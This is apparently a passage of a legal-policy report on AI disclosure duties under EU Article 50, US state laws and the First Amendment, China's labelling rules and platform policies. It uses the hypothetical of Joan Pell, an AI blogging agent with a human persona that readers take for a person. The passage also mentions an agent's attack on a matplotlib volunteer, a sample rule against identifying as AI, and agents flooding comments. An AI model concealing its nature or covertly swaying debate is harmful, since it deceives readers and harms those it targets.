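The main EU rule on AI disclosure is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It places some duties on the provider, which develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, and others on the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. For a blog written by an agent, the provider is typically a software company and the deployer is the agent's operator.

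| Paragraph | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people who interact with it learn that it is an AI |
| 50(2) | Provider | Put a machine-readable mark in generated text, images, audio and video, and offer a way to detect it |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Label deep fakes, and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest |

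Article 50(3), on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, rarely applies to a blog. Article 50(5) requires every notice to be clear and to reach people no later than their first contact with the AI or its output.

Two documents explain how to comply. The European Commission's guidelines, approved on 20 July 2026, are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, appeared on 10 June. It covers marks and labels, and signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must work out for themselves how to comply with Article 50(1), which the Code does not cover.

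### Replies to readers

Article 50(1) applies when an AI system interacts directly with a person. The Commission takes this to mean a two-way exchange, in which the person can give the system input and the system can respond. A single reply is enough, and either side can start the exchange. The disclosure duty applies only if the AI delivers its output itself, so it doesn't arise when a customer service worker uses an AI to help draft an email.

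A resident who comments on one of Joan Pell's posts and gets an answer from Joan has interacted with the agent, and by then she should know that Joan is an AI. Just reading a post doesn't count as interacting. The Commission names AI bots on social networks among the systems covered. The duty to disclose applies even if a person could have stepped in. It doesn't apply to replies that people have properly reviewed and sent themselves, as the main party to the conversation.

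In point 31 of the guidelines, the Commission adds that providers must design agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". Joan's replies would therefore have to disclose that an AI wrote them and that it acts for Martin Reeve. The Commission's reason is that people should be able to tell who authorized the agent and who is accountable for what it does.

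This is the closest the EU rules come to a general duty for agents to disclose their operators, but its legal basis is weak. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI, and the Commission's description of what a notice must contain likewise mentions only that the other party is not human. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, published for consultation in May 2026, had no rule about naming the person behind an agent. A court could decide that the Commission has asked for more than the Act does. The final version illustrates the rule with bookings, correspondence, contracts and purchases, where the other party plainly needs to know whom they are dealing with, but leaves open whether a username would be enough.

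If a provider does not know in advance whether an agent will talk to anyone other than its owner, the Commission expects the provider to build disclosure into the agent's design and to instruct the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. OpenClaw's standard files include no such instruction.

Agents must also disclose that they are AI when someone asks about their nature, or when the conversation suggests that the person is likely to be confused about it. The May draft only encouraged this. The resident who asked whether Joan was in the room for Tuesday's vote seems to take Joan for a person, so a bare "no" would no longer be enough.

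### When is it obvious that an author is an AI?

Under the Act, a provider doesn't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI if that would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard borrowed from consumer law. The Commission tells providers to identify the people likely to encounter the system, including those it was not meant for, and then consider what an average member of that group would realise. The Commission limits the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left".

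A coding assistant available only to professional developers can meet that test, as can a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, but an agent with a human name and face on a public website almost certainly can't. The Commission considers an AI less obvious if it has a human profile picture, and doesn't accept that people recognise AI in a conversation just because they know chatbots exist. It also rules out the exception where the audience includes children, elderly people or others who would find the AI harder to recognise, as the audience of nearly any local blog does.

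One prominent notice before a person's first exchange is usually enough. The Commission wants reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or conversations in which people may become attached to the AI. It also lists notices that are not enough by themselves:

- a disclosure found only in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation;
- a machine-readable mark that the person can't see;
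- a vague word such as "assistant", or a human-like image;
- a general statement that a website's services use AI;
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs".

A line in Joan's biography isn't on the list, but it would probably fail too, because people can comment without opening her profile. Similarly, a maintainer who read only the GitHub discussion, and not MJ Rathbun's website, could have missed that MJ Rathbun was an agent.

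### Marks in the text

Article 50(2) applies whatever a post is about and whether or not anybody replies to it. The provider must mark the output and provide the means to detect the mark. The Commission exempts AI translation and standard editing, such as correcting grammar, but not summaries or rewriting that changes style and meaning. So the duty covers Joan's summaries of council minutes but doesn't apply when the columnist uses a model to tidy her grammar.

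Under the Code, most content needs both digitally signed metadata and a watermark hidden in the content. Text copied from a web page or a chat can't carry metadata, so Bontcheva and colleagues accept a watermark alone. They class text in a PDF, Word or HTML file as "containerised" and require both. A blog post could arguably fall under either rule, since the browser receives an HTML file but a reader who copies from it takes only the words.

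The Code also exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, because current methods can't reliably watermark it. Joan's 600-word posts are above the threshold, but most of its replies are probably below it. The default agent in Wilson and colleagues' experiment averaged 92 words, so much of what it wrote would have needed no watermark.

The threshold comes from the Code, not the Act. The Commission's guidelines exclude only much shorter output, such as single words and image captions, although they don't require providers to do what is technically impossible. Bontcheva and colleagues expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

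Even a marked post may be hard for an ordinary reader to check. Signatories must usually offer the public a free way to detect their marks. For watermarks in free-form text, however, they may restrict access to verified experts such as journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because the results can mislead. A resident of Aldermere might therefore have to ask a reporter to test one of Joan's posts. The reporter would also need to know which company's detector to use, at least until 2 February 2027, when signatories must have a way to make their detectors work together.

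A watermark wouldn't lead either of them to Reeve. The Commission treats the mark as evidence of how content was made, not who made it, and tells providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose.

Providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had a grace period to add marks, which ended on 2 December 2026, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). In August, OpenAI was already marking audio but planned to extend its marks to text later, as standards matured, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai.

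### Likes, clicks and payments

GovAI wants agents' likes and other actions to be labelled as well as their text. In November 2025 it argued that Article 50(2) probably requires providers to mark these actions. The Act defines an AI system partly by its outputs, such as "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments", and a like or a payment fits that description. Agents also typically express their actions as text, which providers have to mark.

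The argument from the definition is too broad by itself, because it would also count a model's internal next-word probabilities as outputs, and nobody needs to see those marked. GovAI accepts this, so it adds that marking actions would be useful and feasible. Platforms could filter out synthetic likes, or at least count them. A web request is structured text, so a provider could add a line such as "AI_generated: True" and sign it digitally to show where the line came from and whether anyone had changed it.

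Under both the draft and the final Commission guidelines, if an agent's action produces text, images, audio or video that people can perceive, the provider must mark that content. A web request or a mouse click needs no mark, because people don't perceive it directly. The Commission reasons that the duty exists to help people tell AI content from other content.

That is sensible for an agent that fetches a weather forecast. It is less convincing for a like, which raises a total that everybody can see even though the request itself is hidden. Suppose one operator's 20 agents each write a long comment in favour of Reeve's flats and then like the other 19 comments. Their provider must mark the 20 comments but does not have to mark any of the 380 likes.

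Marking the likes might not have helped much, though. GovAI concedes that an operator could remove the mark by deleting one line, and that a platform could receive it without showing it to anyone. A watermark would be no better, because web requests are short and must follow an exact format. GovAI hopes websites and phones will eventually refuse contact from agents without a signed label, which would give operators a reason to keep it. Until then, the mark would mainly identify agents whose operators had no reason to conceal them.

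### Labels on posts

Article 50(4) puts the duty to label on the deployer, and it protects people who read the text without interacting with the AI. It covers text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The Commission interprets each part of this broadly. Both opinions and facts can inform the public, and a local matter can be of public interest. One of its examples is very close to *The Public Gallery*: an AI-generated summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council's decision. Fantasy novels and most advertisements fall outside the duty.

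Readers must be able to see the label without special software, so a watermark doesn't count. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest placing the label above the text, near the headline or in a note at the start. Deployers can use a free EU icon made of the letters "AI", with versions that add "generated" or "modified". In user tests across several member states, the versions with an added word were clearer and easier to notice. The label discloses that AI produced the text, and deployers don't have to add who runs the blog.

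A deployer may leave the label off if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Commission's standard, the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance of the text, which includes checking the facts. Correcting the spelling or having a second AI review the text is not enough. An owner who approves forty posts in two minutes would still have to label all of them. The exemption no longer applies if the agent substantively changes a post after the editor has approved it.

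The responsible person or organisation should also publish its identity and contact details somewhere easy to find, although the site's terms and conditions will do. Under the exemption, readers therefore learn who is responsible for the text instead of learning that an AI wrote it. They also get checked facts and someone to complain to. A misquoted councillor would probably prefer this arrangement, but a resident who wants to know whether the author has ever sat through a council meeting would not.

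The exemption also gives operators a reason to employ an editor, or, if they are less scrupulous, to pretend they have one, since a reviewed post needs no label and so avoids the trust penalty. Signatories to the Code must have a review policy and staff to carry it out, but they don't have to document the review of each post, so an authority would find it hard to prove that an editor had only skimmed a post.

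### Joan's portrait

Article 50(4) also requires deployers to label deep fakes. The Act defines these as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, things or events and would falsely seem authentic. The Commission includes people who could plausibly exist and specifically mentions "realistic AI-generated human avatars or personas", so Joan Pell's portrait could count as a deep fake even though Joan Pell has never existed.

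On that reading, a realistic AI-generated portrait of Joan needs its own label. The review exemption applies only to text, so it wouldn't remove this duty. But a court might read "existing" more literally than the Commission does. An operator who wants to avoid the question could use a cartoon or another portrait that nobody would mistake for a photograph.

Deep fakes in evidently artistic or fictional works need only a less intrusive notice. A council blog can't rely on this lighter rule by calling Joan a fictional character, because the Commission says a work that is both informative and creative counts as informative.

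### Who falls outside the rules?

The Act imposes no deployer duties on individuals who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. The draft and final guidelines differ sharply on what this covers. Under the Commission's draft, publishing a deep fake was not purely personal if the deep fake could affect debate on a matter of public interest. In the draft's example, a person who posted a deep fake of the town's mayor to criticise local policy would have had to label it.

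The Commission dropped both the rule and the example from the final guidelines. Under the final version, the deployer's duties do not cover deep fakes that people share on social media in a personal capacity. An activity is professional if the person regularly makes money from it or does it as part of a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. By this test, someone who earns a few euros a month from a newsletter has to label it, while an amateur with 50,000 readers may not have to.

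The new test is easier to apply than one based on whether a post might influence public debate, and it regulates less private speech. But a reader is equally misled whether or not the blogger earns anything. Neither version of the guidelines gives an example of a hobbyist publishing AI text about politics, so it isn't certain that the exclusion covers that case, though the closest examples in the final guidelines suggest it does.

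Free and open-source AI systems have to comply with Article 50, but the Commission exempts open-source components that are not AI systems in themselves. OpenClaw could be classed as a component because it relies on an outside model, or as a system because people install it as a ready-made agent. The company behind the model may not be responsible either, because Article 50 applies to AI systems and does not expressly cover the models inside them. The Commission only encourages model companies to build in marks and other measures.

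If neither of them is the provider, the operator who assembled the agent might be. The Commission treats an organisation as a provider if it builds a chatbot for its own use under its own name, but doesn't discuss someone who downloads a program, connects a model and chooses a persona. Whether that person is a provider matters for hobbyists, because the personal-use exclusion removes a deployer's duties but not a provider's.

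It is also unclear who is responsible when an operator switches off a disclosure that the provider built in. OpenClaw's sample programme includes a rule against identifying as AI, which an operator could copy into any agent that accepts written instructions. The Commission holds providers responsible for a system as they placed it on the market. A company that modifies a system, for instance with new training data, and then puts it into service under its own name becomes a provider. The courts will have to decide whether one sentence in a prompt counts as such a modification.

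Websites and platforms that only host other people's AI content are neither providers nor deployers, so Article 50 doesn't require them to preserve marks and labels, though the Commission strongly encourages it. The largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to reduce risks such as disinformation. The Act lists prominent markings as one possible measure, but only for images, audio and video.

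The AI Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is an experiment on whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A team repeating the University of Zurich's study on Reddit could therefore argue that Article 50 didn't apply to it, although research ethics rules and data protection law would still apply.

### One blog, three operators

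Suppose Aldermere is in Ireland, so EU law clearly applies. (The Act might still apply if Aldermere were in Britain, because it also covers deployers outside the EU who foresee that people in the EU will use their AI's output.) The table assumes that a software company provides the agent and has signed the Code.

| | Hobbyist | Blog run for income | Company with an editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on posts about the council | Probably not required | Required | Not required if the editor checks the facts and the company publishes its contact details |
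| Label on Joan's realistic AI portrait | Probably not required | Probably required | Probably required |
| Disclosure in Joan's replies | Provider must build it in | Provider must build it in | Provider must build it in, but it isn't needed where staff review and send the replies |
| Watermark | Provider must add it to text of 200 tokens or more | Same | Same |

The hobbyist is a retired resident who pays for the agent herself and earns nothing from the blog. She can probably publish every post without a label, so someone who only reads the blog may never learn that Joan is an AI. But someone who comments should learn it from the first reply. If the hobbyist built the agent from OpenClaw, it isn't clear who has to make sure commenters are told.

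Martin Reeve would find it harder to qualify as a hobbyist. He earns nothing directly from the blog, but given his planning application and the slant he asked for, an authority could reasonably treat the blog as part of his lettings business. Reading every post for the first month wouldn't have qualified him for the exemption unless he also checked the facts and published his contact details. He doesn't have to label posts he published before 2 August 2026.

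In the second version, the operator sells subscriptions or advertising. He has to label each new post about the council, and probably Joan's public replies on council business, since these are also published text on a matter of public interest. This duty would apply even if the provider had failed to build disclosure into the agent, because it falls on the operator himself.

In the third version, a media company owns the blog, and an editor checks each post against the minutes before it appears. The company is the deployer, and the editor has no separate duty. If the company also built the agent, it is the provider too. Readers could see an unlabelled article by Joan Pell next to a portrait marked "AI", and below the article a reply in which Joan admits to being an AI acting for the company. Each part would comply with the rules, but a reader might reasonably conclude that a person called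 Joan wrote the article and a bot answered the comments.

### Fines and enforcement

Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a business, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is whichever figure is lower. A firm that runs a local blog and turns over €200,000 a year could face a fine of at most €6,000. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was and whether it was intentional.

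National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission says its AI Office has a limited role, mainly where one company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so a resident of Aldermere could report *The Public Gallery* without showing that it had harmed her.

National governments were slow to prepare. They had until 2 August 2025 to notify the Commission of a single contact point for market surveillance, but only eight member states had done so by March 2026, as 高 reports from a European Parliament briefing. No fine under Article 50 appears to be publicly known as of early December 2026, but a small national case could easily have gone unnoticed.

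About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, and the European Commission counted 266 by 18 November. The section on marks had 103 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the section on labels had 219. OpenClaw is not on the list. Signing doesn't prove compliance, but authorities will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods work.

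## What do other countries require, and how far may a state compel disclosure?

China's labelling rules are nearly as broad as the EU's and cover ordinary text. US states have passed narrower laws on sales, elections, images and companion chatbots, and most of what Joan Pell publishes falls outside all of them. A state that went further would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them.

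### California's bot law

California's SB 1001 took effect in July 2019. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) treats an automated online account as a bot if a person is responsible for almost none of what it posts or does. Using one is illegal only if the operator meets four conditions:

1. The bot communicates or interacts online with a person in California.
2. The operator intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
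3. The purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
4. The operator does this to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

An operator who discloses the use of a bot is not liable. The notice must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot interacts with, but it doesn't have to name the operator.

If Aldermere were in California, Joan would almost certainly count as a bot under the state's law, which applies to any public website, however small. Its reference to sites with 10 million monthly visitors only exempts their service providers. Martin Reeve arguably wants readers to take Joan for a person. But the blog sells nothing, and the planning committee's vote on his flats is not an election. A prosecutor could argue that praising new housing helps a landlord find tenants, but that seems a stretch.

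Even if Joan endorsed a council candidate, the third condition might protect Reeve. An endorsement can be sincere and accurate when its author doesn't exist, and it isn't clear whether a false author is enough to make the content deceptive. The law would also not cover MJ Rathbun's attack on the matplotlib volunteer or the University of Zurich's comments on Reddit, except perhaps any comments that discussed an election.

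SB 1001 has no enforcement clause. Mondaq's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* notes that the law gives individuals no right to sue, though regulators and plaintiffs might try to use the state's unfair competition law. More than seven years later, there appears to be no publicly known case of an operator paying a penalty for breaking SB 1001. That could mean operators comply, undeclared bots are hard to find, or prosecutors can't easily prove all four conditions.

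In 2025 Assemblymember Lori Wilson proposed a much broader duty. *AB 410*, an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version of her bill that dropped the conditions about sales, elections and intent. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with someone, answered truthfully when asked, and didn't try to mislead people about its identity. The bill covered only bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, and the committee understood it to exempt bots with some human oversight. The state's attorney general and local prosecutors could have enforced it.

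Under that bill, the resident who asked whether Joan was in the room would already have known that Joan was a bot. The Assembly passed the bill, but LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that a committee shelved it on 29 August 2025.

### Marks on images but not on text

California's AI Transparency Act, originally SB 942, applies to companies that make generative AI systems. It took effect in August 2026, and the state rewrote it within two months. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the new version, SB 1000, covers any such system open to the public in California, not just those with more than a million monthly users, as the old version did.

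Providers must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio where technically feasible, and offer a free tool that reads it. The mark records the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The original act also made providers offer users a visible label, but SB 1000 removed that requirement.

The act's duties don't cover text, so a company whose system both writes Joan's posts and draws her portrait has to mark only the portrait. The EU's Article 50 requires marks in both. An earlier draft of the act, the California Legislature's *CA SB942*, would have required a tool that could also check text.

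Joan's portrait could still reveal some use of AI. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) describes an amendment that makes large online platforms detect and disclose this kind of data, and TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* gives 1 January 2027 as the date the platforms' duties begin. Someone who saw the portrait on a large social network might then learn that an AI drew it, but not that an AI writes Joan's posts or that Reeve runs the account.

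### Companion chatbots and advertisements

American legislators have paid much more attention to chatbots than to blogs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in one year.

Twelve US states have passed laws on "companion" chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are communicating with an AI. Washington's law also requires providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human. Several other states apply this rule only when the user is a minor.

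These laws might apply to some of Joan's replies. Most cover only bots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Joan has a face and a temperament, and has argued with some residents all winter. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska more broadly cover bots that simulate human conversation. But every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots with business purposes or other narrow functions, and a court may well decide that a council blogger isn't a companion. The laws don't require disclosure to people who only read Joan's posts, because they aren't conversing with a chatbot.

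Advertising law could apply to Joan's face. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe a New York law on "synthetic performers" in advertisements and a similar bill, SB 1050, which California's legislature passed in 2026. The California bill requires a conspicuous notice when an advertisement prominently features an AI-generated human who isn't recognisable as a real person. Reeve would need this notice if he put Joan in an advertisement for his flats, but not for an unpaid post praising them.

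No federal law appears to have overridden these state disclosure rules by early December 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that leading AI executives met President Trump in late September and endorsed industry self-regulation. California's governor signed more AI laws the same week. Companies' voluntary promises don't override state law, though Congress could do so by statute.

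### China's visible and hidden labels

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and impose duties on AI services, platforms and users.

A service that generates text in the manner of a human writer must put a visible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle of the text, or prominently beside it. It must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, giving the provider's name or code and a reference number. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the service may supply it after explaining that the user is now responsible for labelling. The service must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

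Platforms then check what people upload and tell readers how strong the evidence is:

| What the platform finds | What it tells readers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

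The measures require users who publish AI content on a platform to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. They also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label. Pasted text has no metadata, so the platform has to rely on the user's honesty or its own detection.

If Reeve were in China, he would therefore have to declare each of Joan's social network posts as AI-generated. Unlike the EU's rule for deployers, this duty covers text that an editor has reviewed and applies whether or not the blogger earns money. The labels wouldn't name him, but China's Cybersecurity Law requires platforms to verify their users' identities. The state can therefore identify an operator even when readers can't, which lets it punish critics as easily as fraudsters.

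South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also covers generated text. It applies to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it, so the company selling the agent would have duties, but a blogger who only used it probably would not. India's 2026 labelling rules cover audio and visual material, so they would apply at most to Joan's portrait.

| Law | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Text covered? | Sanction |
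|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | Person using the bot | Deception aimed at a sale or an election | Yes | None stated |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Mainly AI providers | Generating images, audio or video | No | $5,000 per violation, counted daily, when the act took effect |
| State companion chatbot laws | Chatbot providers | Conversation with a user | Yes, in conversation | Varies by state |
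| China, labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users | Generating or publishing AI content | Yes | Penalties under other Chinese laws |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI businesses | Offering generative AI to users | Yes | Fines of up to 30 million won |

### Anonymous speech in the United States

US courts have protected anonymous authors for decades, which makes operator disclosure the harder of the two duties to impose there. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) traces the main cases. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance requiring handbills to carry the name and address of the person responsible. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it struck down a similar state law on campaign literature. Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers".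 The Court held that an author may choose anonymity out of fear of retaliation, concern about being shunned or a simple wish for privacy.

A law restricting this kind of political speech must be narrowly tailored to a very strong public interest. A rule requiring Reeve to print his name above every post about the council would closely resemble the Ohio law that the Supreme Court struck down.

The right to speak anonymously has limits. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a requirement that campaign advertisements disclose their sponsors, and it allowed a state to release the names of people who signed a referendum petition. Courts can also order that an anonymous author be identified in a lawsuit. Many follow a version of the test from *Dendrite v. Doe*, a New Jersey case. Under that test, a plaintiff suing for defamation has to try to notify the author, specify the offending statements and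 produce evidence for each part of the claim. The court then weighs the harm to the plaintiff against the author's interest in staying anonymous.

A councillor whom Joan defamed could use this procedure to find Reeve, but it would be slow and expensive. It wouldn't help a councillor who was misquoted in a way that didn't harm her reputation.

### Making people say things they would rather not

Requiring AI disclosure lets the operator stay anonymous but makes him publish a statement he would rather leave out. Courts treat this as compelled speech, and are most tolerant of it in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs. A state may make advertisers include plain facts about what they offer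 if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

A law requiring advertisements to say "An AI wrote this" would be easy to defend, because the statement is a plain fact. But a court would probably apply a stricter test if the law covered a blog post about a planning committee, because the post doesn't propose a sale.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that two California disclosure requirements were probably unconstitutional, even though the required notices were factual. Licensed pregnancy centres had to tell clients about free or cheap services that included abortion, and unlicensed centres had to state that they were unlicensed. The first requirement made centres advertise abortion, which many of them opposed. The second notice was a true statement about the speaker, as an AI label would be, but California had shown only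 a hypothetical harm, and the notice had to appear in large type and in as many as 13 languages on every advertisement.

A legislature would therefore need evidence that readers mistake agents for people and are harmed as a result. The Zurich experiment is good evidence that readers make this mistake. It is harder to show that a mostly accurate blog has harmed anyone.

### Two recent defeats for AI labels

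In *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025), a federal court struck down AB 2839, a California law against deceptive AI content about candidates, in August 2025. The plaintiffs included Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", and the satirical site The Babylon Bee. The law allowed labeled satire, but the required label was so large that it could fill a phone's screen. AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* quotes the judge: "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke".

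Besides the problem with the label's size, the judge found that California's law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, according to Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). The law also let almost anyone bring a complaint, which invited malicious lawsuits. Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025) reports that the judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes, but held that the state could have pursued it with less restriction on speech.

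A judge also found a Montana law likely unconstitutional in September 2026. The law required a disclaimer on AI-generated political advertisements in the 60 days before an election if they depicted a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters. *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that Judge Susan Watters blocked the state from enforcing it, but only against Dan Bartel, a former state lawmaker, and his political action committee. *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (Manney, 2026) attributes the decision to viewpoint discrimination, since the law could require a label on an AI-generated picture that made a candidate look bad but not on one that made her look heroic.

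Both laws concerned depictions of candidates, and no court appears to have decided whether a state can require an agent to disclose that it is an AI. A short label that applied equally to praise and criticism would avoid the most obvious faults of these two laws, but it would still be compelled speech.

### Does an AI agent have a right to free speech?

Lamo and Calo argue that the First Amendment probably covers what bots publish. A program can be a medium for its author's ideas, as a book is, and an author who can't predict a bot's next post doesn't lose protection for that reason. The First Amendment also protects the right to receive information, so readers may have a claim even if the speaker has none.

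They then consider a general law requiring every automated account that interacts socially online to identify itself. Such a law wouldn't directly censor anything, but they find three difficulties with it.

The law would fit its purpose badly. Protecting consumers can justify requiring disclosure from a sales bot, and protecting elections can justify requiring it from a campaign bot, but neither reason applies to a bot that writes surreal stories. Lamo and Calo give the example of @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account whose appeal may depend partly on readers wondering whether a person is behind it. The law would also fail to prevent some of the harm it targets, because many labelled bots together can still make a topic trend or flood a discussion, much as 20 labelled agents could still bury the comments of Aldermere's residents.

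Enforcement could also expose people who never used a bot. Lamo and Calo imagine an anonymous account that repeatedly criticises a local politician, who reports it as an undeclared bot. If a human runs the account, she may have to reveal her identity to the government to prove it, even though the law requires only AI disclosure.

Finally, a label makes all bot speech easy to filter. Platforms could block all of it to save themselves trouble, and foreign governments could use the American label to block bots that criticize them. Lamo and Calo admit that courts may not regard this as a First Amendment violation.

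Their article predates agents like Joan. In 2019 a person could usually prove she was human by holding a conversation, and they warned that this would stop working as bots improved. The improvement in bots now strengthens the cases both for and against mandatory disclosure, because readers need a label more and humans wrongly accused of being bots have a harder time clearing their names.

The committee that analysed AB 410 cites two sources in reply to the claim that such a law violates free speech. The first is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares an AI to a toaster, which has no First Amendment rights, though he adds that restricting an AI's speech might violate the rights of humans. The second is Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. She suggested that constitutional protection may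 weaken when an AI makes the choices, because its output is less closely connected to any human's expression. On this view, an agent that chooses its own subjects and writes unsupervised has no right to free speech, and its operator has at most a weak claim that its posts are protected.

Barrett's opinion doesn't bind other courts, and the committee concedes that the answer depends on how much a human shaped the output. It quotes Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, who think a model may well be a conduit for the views of people who "meticulously craft" what it generates. Joan is an intermediate case, because Reeve doesn't read the posts but did ask for a writer who is dismissive of people who block new housing. When Joan mocks an objector, it expresses an attitude that he chose.

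The reply is also weaker against a disclosure duty than against the idea that software has rights. The duty falls on Reeve, who has First Amendment rights and would have to put a sentence on his website. Readers' rights help him less. They would be a good argument against banning Joan, but a label removes no posts and gives readers more information.

### Which duties could survive in court?

A ban on undeclared bots in commercial dealings has the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. Courts already let states require sellers to disclose facts that prevent consumers from being deceived, and a notice rarely interferes with what a seller wants to say. SB 1001 is even easier to defend because it applies only to operators who intend to deceive. Its reference to sales also helps, because when the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals in *United States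 v. Alvarez* (2012), several justices distinguished such lies from lies told for money or other material gain. A law that punished an agent merely for claiming to be human would be easier to challenge.

Disclosure in election campaigns is the next most defensible requirement, provided the label is small and treats both sides alike. Lamo and Calo accept that protecting elections can justify it, but warn that campaigning is hard to distinguish from ordinary political talk. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment on SB 1001, recommends that lawmakers widen the commercial part of the law so that the law doesn't appear to single out politics.

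The EU requires a label on roughly all AI-written text about public affairs. Such a rule would be much harder to defend in the United States, where courts are suspicious of laws that depend on the subject of the text. Extending the rule to every subject would solve that problem, but the state would then have to explain why a surreal story needs a label. The committee argues that AB 410 did not depend on what a bot said, and that people in almost any setting have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a human. That argument is respectable, but no court appears to have accepted it for AI.

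A duty to answer truthfully when a reader asks would probably be easier to defend than a label on every post. It applies when someone is in doubt, covers every subject equally, and leaves most of a blog or story untouched. An artist whose work depends on ambiguity could still object, as could an operator who would rather say nothing. A law could meet the operator's objection by letting the agent decline to answer, provided the agent doesn't claim to be human.

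Requiring the operator's name on every post is the least likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, because of *McIntyre*. A confidential record that a court could open after a serious complaint would be more likely to survive. But if only operators of AI agents had to register, officials would need a way to decide which anonymous blogs had a human author, and those authors would again be under pressure to identify themselves. Lamo and Calo suggest letting a platform or another third party certify that an account belongs to a human without identifying the person. Prosecutors don't currently have to accept such a certificate, so the law would need to require them to.

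## What do platforms require of automated accounts?

The First Amendment restricts governments but not private companies, so a platform can demand disclosures that an American state probably couldn't. X, for example, requires a bot's operator to label the account as automated and to state in its biography who runs it. Most other platforms require less. Several require labels on realistic AI video but not on text, so an agent that only writes can follow their labelling rules without disclosing that it is AI.

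In the table, a date shows when the platform announced or last updated its rule. The other rules are undated or long-standing, and platforms can change them at any time.

| Platform | May an agent have an account? | What needs a label | Does text count? | Do readers learn who the operator is? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (April 2026) | Yes, but AI replies need X's approval | The account | Yes | Yes, in the biography | Suspension |
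| Reddit (March 2026) | Yes | The account | Yes, from automated accounts | No | Restriction or removal |
| Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Personal Facebook profiles are for real people | Realistic AI video and audio | No | No | Possible, but unspecified |
| YouTube (May 2026) | A person or company holds the channel | Realistic AI video | No | No | YouTube can add the label or remove the video |
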